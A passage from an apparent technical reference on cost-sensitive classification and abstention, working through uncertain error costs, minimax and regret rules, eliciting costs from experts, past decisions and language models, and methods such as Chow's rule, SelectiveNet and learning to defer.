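If the program can't learn anything more, it makes the same decision as it would if the average cost matrix were known to be the true one. This assumes that the uncertainty about the costs is unrelated to which class is the true one. If they are related, each entry for true class j should be the average cost over only the cases where j is the true class.

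Suppose that labeling a person as a gorilla costs 1 with a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 with a probability of 0.1, for an average of 1,000.9. As in the original example, labeling a gorilla as a person costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2. If the photograph has a 0.03 probability of showing a person, the label "gorilla" has an expected cost of about 30, so the program abstains. It would also abstain if it were certain that the cost was 1,000.9. Uncertainty about the cost doesn't make the program abstain if the average stays low. If it thinks the cost is equally likely to be 0 or 2, it will apply the label, at an expected cost of 0.03.

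Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove a related result about whole classifiers. If the threshold stays fixed, the average cost over any range of cost ratios centered on one half equals the error rate, however wide the range is.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) accepts that a program can average out uncertainty about its objective if nobody can resolve it, but says this is invalid when the program can get more evidence about the true objective. The case for the proposal therefore depends on asking people.

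### What an answer is worth

Suppose that the program can learn the true cost before it acts on the same photograph. There is a 0.9 probability that the answer is 1, in which case it applies the label "gorilla" at an expected cost of 0.03. There is a 0.1 probability that the answer is 10,000, in which case it abstains at a cost of 0.2. Before it asks, its expected cost is

0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.047

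Without the answer, the program abstains at a cost of 0.2, so the answer is worth up to 0.153. The program should ask if the question costs less than that. The value depends on the probability that the photograph shows a person, as this reference's own calculations show:

| Probability of a person | Best action without asking | Expected cost | Expected cost with the answer | Value of the answer |
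|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Abstain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | Abstain | 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.153 |
| 0.001 | Abstain | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.179 |
| 0.0001 | "Gorilla" | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| 0.00001 | "Gorilla" | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

The answer is worthless in the first and last rows because it would not change the decision.

At a probability of 0.0001, the program would apply the label if it had to act at once. If it can instead hold the photograph back until somebody answers, and the delay costs 0.05, the total expected cost of waiting is 0.07. This is less than the 0.10 for applying the label now, so the program should wait. If the cost were known to be 1,000.9, the program would apply the label immediately. Uncertainty about the costs is therefore a reason to say "don't know" here, but only until the answer arrives.

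The program could instead ask what the photograph shows. In the main example, a reliable answer would reduce the expected cost from 0.2 to 0, so it is worth 0.2, more than the answer about cost is worth for one photograph. But it helps with only that photograph. The answer about cost applies to every similar photograph, so for 10,000 of them it is worth up to 1,530, and a single conversation might provide it.

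*CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that follow instructions, uses the first kind of question, about the case at hand. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. The operator supplies a cost for each combination of instruction type and action. For example, asking about a clear instruction costs 1 and refusing it costs 4. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot refuses when the probability that it is clear is below 2/5. After asking a question, the robot uses the person's reply to decide again.

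The robot does not ask about the costs, but the researchers repeated their analysis with ten other cost matrices, including some in which executing an unsafe instruction costs as little as 5 or as much as 100. Developers can run the same kind of check to see whether an answer about costs could change the decision.

When one possible cost is very large, people's answers have to be extremely reliable to be useful. The photograph discussed earlier has a 0.03 probability of showing a person. If the person asked wrongly says "1" one time in 20 when the true cost is 10,000, and otherwise answers correctly, the program should still give the higher cost a probability of about 0.6 percent after hearing "1". The average cost is then about 56, which gives "gorilla" an expected cost of about 1.7. The program should therefore abstain whatever the person says, and asking helps only if people make this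 mistake less than about one time in 200.

A decision based on the prior is just as sensitive to rare possibilities. Nearly all of the average of 1,000.9 comes from the 0.1 probability of the higher cost. If that probability were 0.0001, the average would be about 2, and the program should apply the label whenever the chance of a person is below 10 percent. It is hard to see what data a developer could use to determine which of these two priors is right.

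### Planning for the worst cost matrix

A developer who does not trust any prior can use the minimax rule, which picks the option with the lowest worst-case cost. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, apply this rule to training two-class classifiers. Their method is meant for cases where experts disagree about the costs, or where one classifier has to serve several settings. Given a list of cost matrices, they look for the classifier with the lowest total cost under whichever matrix is worst for it.

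They reduce this to simpler problems:

1. Delete any matrix whose costs are all equal to or lower than those of another matrix.
2. For each remaining matrix, find the classifier with the lowest total cost. This is an ordinary cost-sensitive learning problem.
3. For each pair of matrices, find the minimax classifier for those two alone.
4. From all these classifiers, choose the one with the lowest worst-case cost over the whole list.

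With ten matrices, this means solving at most 10 ordinary problems and 45 problems with two matrices each. Pairs are enough because the total cost under each matrix first falls and then rises along the convex hull, going from classifiers with few false alarms to those with many. The worst-case cost at any point is the highest of these curves, so its minimum must be either the bottom of a single curve or a point where a falling curve crosses a rising one.

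For classifiers A and B from the start of this section, one expert thinks a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. A second thinks a miss costs 2 and a false alarm costs 5.

| Choice | Cost, first expert | Cost, second expert | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 818 | 170 | 818 | 494 |
| B | 398 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 704 |
| A for a random 48.6% of inputs, B for the rest | 602 | 602 | 602 | 602 |

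A developer who gives the two experts equal weight should choose A. One who follows the minimax rule should choose the random mixture, which raises the average cost by 108 but lowers the worst-case cost from 818 to 602.

This comparison makes sense only if both experts use the same unit. Multiplying a single cost matrix by a constant never changes the best decision, but multiplying one of several matrices can. Dividing the second expert's costs by 5 makes a false alarm cost 1 and a miss 0.4. Neither cost is higher than the first expert's, so step 1 deletes the second expert's matrix and the rule chooses B. For this reason, Wang and Tang object to an earlier method that scales every matrix so that one type of error costs 1. The average matrix also depends on the units, so the experts should first agree on a unit, such as dollars.

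For a single photograph, the minimax rule uses only the highest possible cost. If that cost is M and the probability that the photograph shows a person is p, the label "gorilla" has a worst-case expected cost of p × M. The program therefore uses the label only when p is below 0.2/M, which is one in 50,000 if M is 10,000.

If the cost of wrongly applying a label has no upper bound, the program never uses the label when there is any chance of error. Image classifiers normally give every class a probability above zero, so there is always some chance of error, and the rule has the same effect as removing the label, as Google did.

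If abstaining has a limited cost, a rule that minimizes the worst-case cost will never choose a label that could lead to a mistake of unlimited cost. This may be sensible for one label, but if every label could lead to such a mistake, the program would always abstain. If abstaining could also have an unlimited cost, as when a patient with cancer gets no diagnosis, every action would have an infinite worst case and the rule could not choose between them. Minimizing the expected cost can fail in the same way. For example, if the probability that the cost exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1, the expected cost is infinite.

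### Minimizing regret

A less cautious rule is based on regret, which is how much more an action costs than the best action would have cost. In *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, Horowitz and Lee (2026) show how to keep the largest possible regret low when errors have unequal costs and the classifier can abstain. They assume the costs are known but the right answer is not. Their model gives each input a score that should be positive for one answer and negative for the other, but the data may only narrow the score to an interval.

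If the interval lies on one side of zero, the classifier gives the corresponding answer. If it includes values on both sides, the classifier should abstain, as long as the regret from abstaining is no greater than the regret from either mistake. Otherwise, it should take the action with the smallest possible regret. For example, an employer deciding whether to call a job applicant for an interview could abstain by asking for more information or putting the applicant on a waiting list.

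In the original gorilla example, the rule compares a regret of 1,000 for labeling a person as a gorilla, 1 for the opposite mistake and 0.2 for abstaining. When the score could be positive or negative, the classifier abstains. If the regret for abstaining were 2, it would always answer "person" in such cases. Raising the 1,000 to a million would change neither decision, because of the two mistakes, only the one with the smaller regret affects whether the classifier abstains.

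The rule also ignores how likely each class is within the ambiguous cases. This is reasonable for the problem Horowitz and Lee study, which includes classifying people whose characteristics do not appear in the data, but it is too cautious for a classifier with good probabilities. Suppose a photograph is 99.9999 percent likely to show a gorilla, and labeling a person "gorilla" costs 1,000. The label "gorilla" then has an expected cost of 0.001, but under the rule the classifier abstains, at a cost of 0.2, if it cannot exclude a person.

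When abstaining is impossible, a classifier using Horowitz and Lee's rule picks a label at random in ambiguous cases, with probabilities that depend on the regret from each mistake. In the gorilla example, it would answer "person" 1,000 times out of 1,001 and "gorilla" once. Compared with always answering "person", this would reduce the largest expected regret from 1 to 0.999. Few developers would deliberately risk labeling a person "gorilla" for such a small gain.

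Regret can also guide a decision when the costs are uncertain. The table below applies three rules to the earlier case, in which the grave error costs either 1 or 10,000. The calculations are original to this reference.

| Rule | What the developer has to know | Uses "gorilla" if the chance of a person is below |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | The possible costs and their probabilities | 1 in 5,000 |
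| Minimax regret | The lowest and highest possible costs | 1 in 25,000 |
| Minimax | The highest possible cost | 1 in 50,000 |

Minimax regret is less strict than minimax because it also counts what the program loses by abstaining when the mistake would have cost only 1. But if the cost has no upper bound, the program never uses the label under either rule.

Neither minimax rule takes account of how likely the higher cost is. If its probability fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, the expected-cost rule would allow the label whenever the chance of a person was below 1 in 10, but the two minimax limits would not change. The minimax rules would then withhold a useful label from many photographs because of a cost that almost certainly isn't the real one. But a developer who assumed 0.0001 when the right figure was 0.1 would apply labels with an expected cost of up to 100, or 500 times the cost of abstaining.

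## Learning the costs from people

The rules for uncertain costs all still need someone to supply a range or a prior, and a classifier with a thousand classes can make 999,000 kinds of mistake. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours. Developers therefore have to ask for fewer numbers or learn the costs without asking for any.

### Asking for fewer numbers

The simplest way to shrink the matrix is to sort the classes into groups and set one cost for each ordered pair of groups. With 20 groups, there are 380 costs between groups and 20 within them.

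*Some Mistakes are More Mistaken Than Others* forms the groups from the error costs. Its author, Wild, worked on website filtering at the security company Sophos, where labeling a news site as a business site is a minor error and labeling a pornographic site as children's entertainment is a serious one. The method groups classes when confusing them is a minor error, then trains a network to predict both the exact class and its group, at several levels of grouping. People and gorillas would end up in different groups, unlike in a biological taxonomy. But the clustering needs at least a rough cost matrix. Training on the groups also treats both directions of an error alike, so blocking a children's site as pornographic counts as much as the reverse.

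A low-rank matrix can assign different costs to a mistake and its reverse. Each cost is the sum of a few patterns, and each pattern multiplies one number for the predicted class by one for the true class. Suppose every mistake costs 1 + a(k) × b(j), where a(k) is 1 for animal labels and 0 for the rest, and b(j) is 999 for people and 0 for everything else. Labeling a person as any animal then costs 1,000, and every other mistake costs 1, including labeling a gorilla as a person. Neither class weights nor a tree can produce these costs. Each pattern takes at most 2,000 numbers to specify, but someone has to think of the pattern first.

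Developers can also replace exact costs with a few levels of harm. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), which scores errors in reading scanned text, uses five levels spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so the worst error is only four times as bad as the mildest error scored above 0. If costs differ by orders of magnitude, making each level ten times the one below would make more sense.

### Comparing classifiers instead of stating costs

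Koyejo says in *How effective is your classifier?* that experts give inaccurate answers when asked to put a value on a classifier, and more accurate ones when asked which of two they prefer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced metric elicitation, which relies on such preferences. The expert sees each classifier's confusion matrix, a table counting its correct answers and its mistakes of each kind, and picks the better classifier.

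For a two-class model with good probabilities, each decision threshold is the best choice for one cost ratio, so an expert's favorite threshold reveals the costs. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, search for it as follows:

1. Start with the thresholds from 0 to 1. Take the two ends, the middle and the two quarter points, which gives five classifiers.
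2. Ask the expert to compare each neighboring pair. This takes four comparisons.
3. The expert's approval should rise to a single peak and then fall, so the answers show which half of the range (lower, middle or upper) contains the favorite. Keep that half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint.

Narrowing the range to 0.05 takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes 28. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and that no method can improve on that rate.

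They also allow for wrong answers, but only when the expert considers two classifiers almost equally good. If the expert can't detect differences smaller than e, the error in the recovered weights grows with √e. Costs change slowly near the best threshold, so classifiers with quite different thresholds can look equally good. This error is fairly harmless for the classifier in question, because the expert hardly minds which threshold the developer picks. A careless answer to an easy comparison is more dangerous, since it can discard the half of the range that contains the right threshold. Asking each question several times would reduce that risk.

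Ali and colleagues ran the first test with real people. Ten volunteers aged 25 to 28 compared classifiers for breast cancer. All of them thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none was fully sure how much worse. By our calculation, their choices implied that a miss was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad. The volunteers then made 15 more comparisons each, and the weights inferred from their earlier choices predicted between 73 and 100 percent of each person's answers. The study had no baseline, so it is unclear how much better this is than assuming the same typical ratio for everyone.

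Some of the disagreement is large enough to change which classifier the volunteers would prefer. Classifiers A and B in the previous section are equally good when a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm. Based on their ratios, two volunteers would prefer A, five would prefer B, and three would be nearly indifferent. A developer can keep the whole range of ratios and use the methods for uncertain costs instead of averaging them. It may also help to describe how each mistake affects the patient, which the volunteers said they would have liked.

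The search is also imprecise when one mistake is far worse than the other. The two volunteers whose ratio was estimated at 31 could have had any ratio from about 20 to 63, because the search divides thresholds evenly. Dividing the logarithm of the ratio evenly would work better. Twenty comparisons could then narrow a range from 1 to 1,000,000 down to a factor of two. But the expert would have to compare classifiers that differ in how often they make a very rare mistake, such as in one case in 100,000 versus three.

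*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method to more classes. We calculated the last column of the table by applying the thesis's formulas to a thousand classes.

| What the search recovers | 3 classes | 4 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per class | 56 comparisons | 84 | 27,972 |
| A cost for every kind of mistake | 320 comparisons | 704 | About 64 million |

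64 million comparisons would take one person almost 90 years of full-time work at ten seconds each. Learning only the class weights would take about two weeks, but they can't give one harmful confusion its own cost. Sorting the classes into ten groups first would leave 90 costs between groups to learn, which would take about 5,700 comparisons, or 16 hours. The published counts come from simulated experts who never made a mistake.

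### Inferring costs from past decisions

Some people have already made thousands of decisions that depend on the costs. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies how to infer the costs from those decisions, a problem called inverse decision theory. In its main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. As with the Brier score, a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, so an ideal doctor treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least c.

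Suppose a doctor sends home patients whose probability of having a heart attack is 2 or 5 percent and treats those whose probability is 8 or 30 percent. Then c lies between 0.05 and 0.08, so the doctor considers a miss 11.5 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Patients who are certainly having a heart attack provide no information about c, because the doctor would treat them whatever its value. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is clear, no method can recover c, however many decisions it observes.

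The number of decisions needed depends on how many cases fall near the threshold. An estimate of c can be wrong by more than ε only if the record has no case within ε above c, or none within ε below it. Suppose that each of these two bands contains at least a share p × ε of all cases, where p measures how common borderline cases are. The chance that m decisions all miss a given band is then at most e^(−mpε). To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it is enough to have

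m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 369 decisions locate c to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the same precision and confidence require 3,689. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do this with substantially fewer decisions.

These numbers are for a doctor who decides ideally. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies to the probabilities based on those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the required number of decisions grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many.

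For a mistake 1,000 times as bad as its opposite, c is about 0.001. Estimating c to within 0.0005 would take about 7,400 decisions even with p at 1, and the observer would need to know each patient's probability very accurately. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities, but concede that this is rare in practice. Suppose a patient's records suggest a 1 percent chance of a heart attack, but the doctor notices that the patient is pale and puts the chance at 10 percent. To an observer who has only the records, the decision to treat seems to imply that a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but the doctor's estimate implies only that it is at least 9 times as bad.

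Costs inferred from decisions can also differ from the costs people state. Laidlaw and Russell point to evidence that people judge choices described to them differently from choices they experience, and suggest that real decisions may be the better guide. But a doctor's decisions may reflect a fear of lawsuits or a shortage of beds. Comparing the inferred costs with official guidelines can expose such influences. An observer can also infer c separately for different groups of patients. If a doctor treats insured patients at a 5 percent risk but uninsured patients only at 15 percent, a developer should not copy those costs into a classifier.

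### Costs attached to single examples

In all of these methods, the cost depends only on the predicted class and the true one. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, instead give every example its own cost, on the principle that a mistake on a clear case is worse than one on a borderline case. When several people have voted on an example, they calculate

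Δ = ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

The sign of Δ gives the correct label and its size gives the cost of a mistake. A vote of 10 to 0 gives a cost of 2.40 and a vote of 6 to 4 gives 0.34, so a mistake on the unanimous example costs about seven times as much. For a measurement with a cutoff, such as blood pressure, the cost is the distance from the cutoff. For a confidence rating, it is the distance from the middle of the scale.

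Their measure, normalized excess cost (NEC), is the total cost of the misclassified examples divided by the total cost of all examples. If every example costs the same, NEC is the error rate. The table compares simple models on the five datasets, trained with and without weighting each example by its cost.

| Dataset | Source of costs | Error rate | NEC | NEC with weighted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
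| Toxic online comments | Votes | 5.34% | 1.76% | 1.79% |
| Injured turkeys in barn photographs | Votes | 6.68% | 4.16% | 3.55% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from cutoff | 21.68% | 14.83% | 14.46% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | Language model's rating | 11.73% | 10.39% | 11.08% |
| Synthetic data | Built into the data | 4.55% | 0.50% | 0.40% |

NEC is below the error rate on every dataset, so the models made more of their mistakes on borderline cases. Weighted training clearly helped only on the synthetic data, where the inputs almost completely determine the costs. It showed a gain on turkeys, but the confidence intervals overlap. On plants, weighting made results worse when the researchers trained only a final layer, but it reduced NEC from 9.34 to 8.77 percent when they trained the whole network. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weights help when a model can predict the costs from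 the input. This is a second reason for weak results, besides the tendency of the weights' effect to fade in deep networks.

The clarity of a case is a poor measure of how much harm a mistake would do. If people split evenly over whether a dim photograph shows a person or a gorilla, the estimated cost of either label is close to zero, although labeling a person "gorilla" could be a grave insult. On the comments, NEC had almost no correlation (0.02) with a standard score that counts missed positives more heavily than false alarms. NEC also ranked models in nearly the same order as the error rate did, so it is more useful for judging how serious a model's errors are than for choosing between models.

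Votes also depend on who is voting. If only two of ten people recognize a slur, the formula labels the comment "not toxic" and assigns a cost of 1.10 to flagging it. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge this danger for marginalized groups. They recommend recruiting varied annotators, reporting who they were, and checking whether low agreement is concentrated on particular groups.

### Asking a language model

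A language model could rate all 999,000 kinds of mistake at little expense, but the evidence on whether its ratings would match people's is mixed. When Kang and Mussmann compared costs based on a language model's confidence with costs based on human votes, the rank correlation was only 0.09 on 500 comments and 0.25 on 300 turkey photographs. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports much better agreement. A language model scored the severity of other models' factual errors from 0 to 4, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with human ratings. The tasks were different, and it may be easier for a language model to judge how bad an error is than to predict where people will disagree. Error rates in that study left 64.5 percent of the variation in the models' severity profiles unexplained, so counting mistakes was a worse guide to severity than in the ImageNet results.

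Good agreement overall can hide disagreement about one type of harm. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compares people's and models' quality scores, out of 100, for 64 items containing different kinds of error. In the tests that used more than text, people scored items with the wrong gender about 28 points lower than items with the reference type of error. GPT-4o scored them 9 points lower, and Doubao, a Chinese model, scored them 14 points lower. A developer who used either model's scores would set the cost of gender errors too low.

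Language models may also fail to act on costs they are given. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, told four models how much worse a missed case of diabetes was than a false alarm, or the reverse. Using 11 cost ratios and three phrasings, they measured how strongly each model leaned toward calling a patient high-risk. That tendency should rise with the cost of a miss and fall with the cost of a false alarm, but only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing showed both effects. Every model internally represented the patient's risk and which error was worse, but did not reliably combine the two. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. A developer can avoid the problem by asking the model for probabilities and costs separately, then applying the expected-cost rule in ordinary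 code.

Inverse decision theory offers a way to check a model's stated costs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers a model's implicit costs from its choices to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers also ask the model for its probability of illness, because the costs implied by a choice depend on that probability.

It would be sensible to have a language model draft the matrix and people review the entries it marks as serious, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample can still miss serious entries. If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen entries marked as minor and find nothing serious, they can be 95 percent sure that fewer than 1 percent of the entries marked as minor are serious. In a matrix of 999,000 entries, that could still leave nearly 10,000 serious ones marked as minor.

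### Whose costs count

The people who supply the costs are often not the people harmed by the mistakes. Suppose 980 of 1,000 people surveyed think labeling a person as a gorilla costs 1, and the 20 who have faced that insult think it costs 1,000. The average is about 21. If abstaining costs 0.2, an app using the average would apply the label whenever the chance that it was labeling a person was below about 1 in 105, while a cost of 1,000 would require a chance below 1 in 5,000. The median answer is 1, which would raise the limit to 1 in 5.

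Averaging is wrong here because the cost applies only when the mistake happens, and it happens mostly to people among the 20. Developers should give most weight to the people a mistake would affect, even if they are a small share of users. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) extends the comparison method to classifiers whose error rates differ between sensitive groups, and recovers how an expert trades off accuracy against fairness. The expert can then see unequal treatment, but the method still depends on someone choosing the expert.

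None of these methods reliably finds a harm that nobody has imagined. An expert comparing two confusion matrices will not notice a harmful confusion if the matrices combine it with harmless ones. Past decisions do not include mistakes that only the new system makes. When annotators all agree that a photograph shows a person, their agreement gives the same high cost to misclassifying it as "gorilla" or as "bicycle".

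Asking people about broad categories of mistakes offers some protection, because a high cost for labeling a person as any animal covers insults that nobody listed. Developers can also add costs after launch when users complain, as Alciné did, but by then somebody has been harmed. Another option is to give every unreviewed kind of mistake a high default cost and lower it after review. With a default of 100 and an abstention cost of 0.2, the classifier would name a class only if the unreviewed alternatives had a combined probability below 0.2 percent. It would abstain often at first, and reviewers could start with the confusions that cause the most abstentions.

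## How a classifier decides to abstain, and which errors it misses

A classifier should abstain when every answer it could give has a higher expected cost than abstaining. Most systems that abstain use a simpler test, based only on the probability of the most likely class. This test works well when all mistakes are equally bad, but otherwise it can miss the most harmful ones. A classifier whose classes form a tree can also answer with a broader class, but the methods below either give a full answer or abstain.

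### Chow's rule

The simple test goes back to C. K. Chow, who introduced it in a 1957 paper on character recognition. Suppose that every mistake costs 1, correct answers cost nothing and abstaining costs d. The best answer is the top class. If its probability is p_max, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p_max. Abstaining is cheaper when d is less than that, so the classifier should

abstain when p_max < 1 − d

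If a mistake costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, the classifier answers only when the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.8. With two classes, that probability is never below 0.5, so the classifier should never abstain if abstaining costs more than 0.5. With a thousand classes, that probability can be as low as 0.001, so abstaining can be worthwhile even when it costs nearly as much as a mistake.

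Two classes with unequal costs need two thresholds. Let p be the probability of the positive class. Answering "positive" is cheaper than abstaining if (1 − p) C(1,0) is below d, and answering "negative" is cheaper if p C(0,1) is below d. The classifier should therefore abstain when

d / C(0,1) < p < 1 − d / C(1,0)

If a miss costs 99, a false alarm costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, the classifier should abstain when the probability of a positive is between about 0.002 and 0.8. As the cost of abstaining, d, rises, these two limits move toward each other. Once they meet, the classifier always answers, using the ordinary threshold for unequal costs. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes abstention disappearing in the same way for classifiers with a separate cutoff for each label.

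### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the average cost over those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

The table shows four points on such a curve for a calibrated classifier that labels 1,000 photographs. These figures and the other worked examples in this section are this reference's own. Every mistake has a cost of 1, except that in the last column one of the two most confident mistakes has a cost of 1,000.

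| Answers if top probability is at least | Coverage | Mistakes | Selective risk | Total cost if abstaining costs 0.2 | Selective risk with one grave mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 120 | 0.120 | 120 | 1.12 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 32 | 0.040 | 72 | 1.29 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8 | 0.013 | 88 | 1.68 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 2 | 0.005 | 122 | 2.50 |

With uniform costs, the selective risk falls from 12 percent to 0.5 percent, and the total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.80, as Chow's rule predicts. In the last column, the risk rises as the classifier abstains more often. Abstaining removes 118 low-cost mistakes but keeps the high-cost one, so the average cost of an answer more than doubles.

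### A threshold on confidence

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned a confidence threshold into a guarantee. The user states the highest acceptable error rate and how sure they want to be of meeting it, and the method looks for the threshold with the highest coverage:

1. Take a trained network and use the probability of its top class as its confidence.
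2. Sort a set of new labeled examples by confidence.
3. Try a threshold and count the mistakes among the examples above it.
4. Work out the highest true error rate that is compatible with that count at the chosen level of certainty.
5. If this is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more inputs. Otherwise raise it. Repeat steps 3 to 5 as a binary search.

In a test on ImageNet, the method could keep a ResNet-50 network's error below 2 percent, with 99.9 percent certainty, while the network answered 59 percent of the test photographs. An answer counted as an error only if all five of the network's guesses were wrong. When only the first guess counted, the network could answer 26 percent of the photographs under the same 2 percent limit and 49 percent under a 5 percent limit. When the network answered 60 percent of the photographs, its first-guess error was 10 percent with the simpler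 confidence measure and above 20 percent with a more elaborate one, which runs the network many times with random units switched off.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a target error rate because costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. But an error rate counts every mistake equally, and they left separate control of false positives and false negatives to future work.

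### Training the selector with the classifier

A network trained to answer everything uses part of its capacity on inputs it will later decline. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed training a classifier together with a selector that decides whether to use it. The penalty is 1 if the selector accepts an example and the classifier gets it wrong, a fixed amount c if the selector rejects it, and 0 otherwise. This penalty changes in jumps, which makes it hard to train on directly, so the method uses a smoother loss that is never lower than the penalty. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) report in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the approach worked for two classes, but that later researchers showed its losses could not lead to the best decisions with more than two.

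Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built the selector into a deep network. The network has a shared body and three outputs:

1. The prediction output names a class.
2. The selection output gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers if the number is high enough.
3. The auxiliary output also names a class. The network uses it only during training, when it has to classify every example.

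The developer chooses a target coverage. The training loss is the average loss on the accepted examples, plus a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall in coverage, plus the ordinary loss of the auxiliary output. Without the auxiliary output, the network would focus on a subset of the examples before it had learned basic features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong subset. After training, the developer adjusts the threshold on new examples, which need no labels, until coverage matches the target.

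The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Coverage | Threshold on confidence | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

At 80 percent coverage, mistakes fall by about 18 percent, or two per thousand answers. This improvement requires training a separate network for each target coverage.

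*AbstainGNN* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a version for graphs such as the structures of molecules, first trains the classifier, then uses its predictions to calibrate the selector. At equal rejection rates, this reduced selective risk by an average of 16.8 percent on MUTAG, the dataset where it helped most.

Both networks were trained and tested with uniform costs. A developer could put a cost matrix into the loss, but the selector would still need examples of serious mistakes, and a large network that classifies all its training data correctly provides none.

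### Modeling the person who takes over

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every abstention. If a doctor or a moderator takes over, the cost depends on how well that person handles the particular case. Mozannar and Sontag show that when all mistakes cost the same and the person's time is free, the classifier should defer if

p_max ≤ probability that the person is right about this input

Suppose a classifier is 95 percent sure about one X-ray and 75 percent sure about another. If the radiologist is right about 99 percent of cases like the first and 70 percent of cases like the second, the classifier should hand the first to the radiologist and answer the second itself. A classifier following Chow's rule would never do this, because it abstains on the less certain case first.

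Mozannar and Sontag train for this by adding one output, "defer", to an ordinary network. Each training example needs the true class and the expert's answer. The loss for an example is

−log(share of the true class) − log(share of "defer"), with the second term only if the expert was right

where the shares are the network's outputs, scaled to add up to 1. If the expert was wrong, the network learns only to name the right class. They proved that the network with the lowest expected loss follows the deferral rule above.

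A simpler method trains the classifier alone, estimates separately how often the expert is right, and compares the two. This can fail when the model has limited capacity. In one example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can draw only one straight boundary. If the classifier is trained alone, that boundary is fitted to both groups at once and fits neither. Training it together with the deferral rule can prevent this, because the expert can handle the larger group while the boundary is fitted to the smaller one.

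They also give a more general loss that accepts any cost for each action, including deferral. For each training example, an action's weight is the highest cost of any action minus its own cost. In the gorilla example, the costs for a photograph of a person are 1,000 for "gorilla", 0 for "person" and 0.2 for abstaining, so the weights are 0, 1,000 and 999.8. For a photograph of a gorilla, the weights are 1, 0 and 0.8. If a photograph has a 3 percent chance of showing a person, the best possible network gives abstaining a share of 49.8 percent, "person" 48.6 percent and "gorilla" 1.6 percent, so it correctly abstains. A small training error could make it answer "person" instead, but that mistake would have a low cost. The loss handles the full cost matrix in theory, but the effect of weights as unequal as 1,000 and 1 may fade in a large network, as it did in the earlier experiments on class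 weights.

### Separate error limits for each class

A developer who can't state costs may still be able to set a limit for each kind of error. Without abstention, a two-class classifier may be unable to meet both limits, because reducing one error increases the other. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) train two rules. One marks a region that must contain, for example, 95 percent of the positives, and the other a region that must contain 95 percent of the negatives. The classifier answers when an input falls in only one region and abstains when it falls in both. Training makes the overlap between the regions as small as possible.

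The new method was compared with an earlier one by Lei (2014), which sets thresholds on estimated class probabilities. Both methods had an error rate limit of 5 percent for each class. The new method's figures are for the version that usually abstained least.

| Dataset | Abstention, Lei's method | Abstention, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal conditions (310 patients) | 35.1% | 25.9% |
| Particle showers seen by a telescope | 59.7% | 43.3% |
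| Nasal and oral vowels | 56.1% | 44.8% |
| Faults in electric motors | 28.3% | 1.7% |

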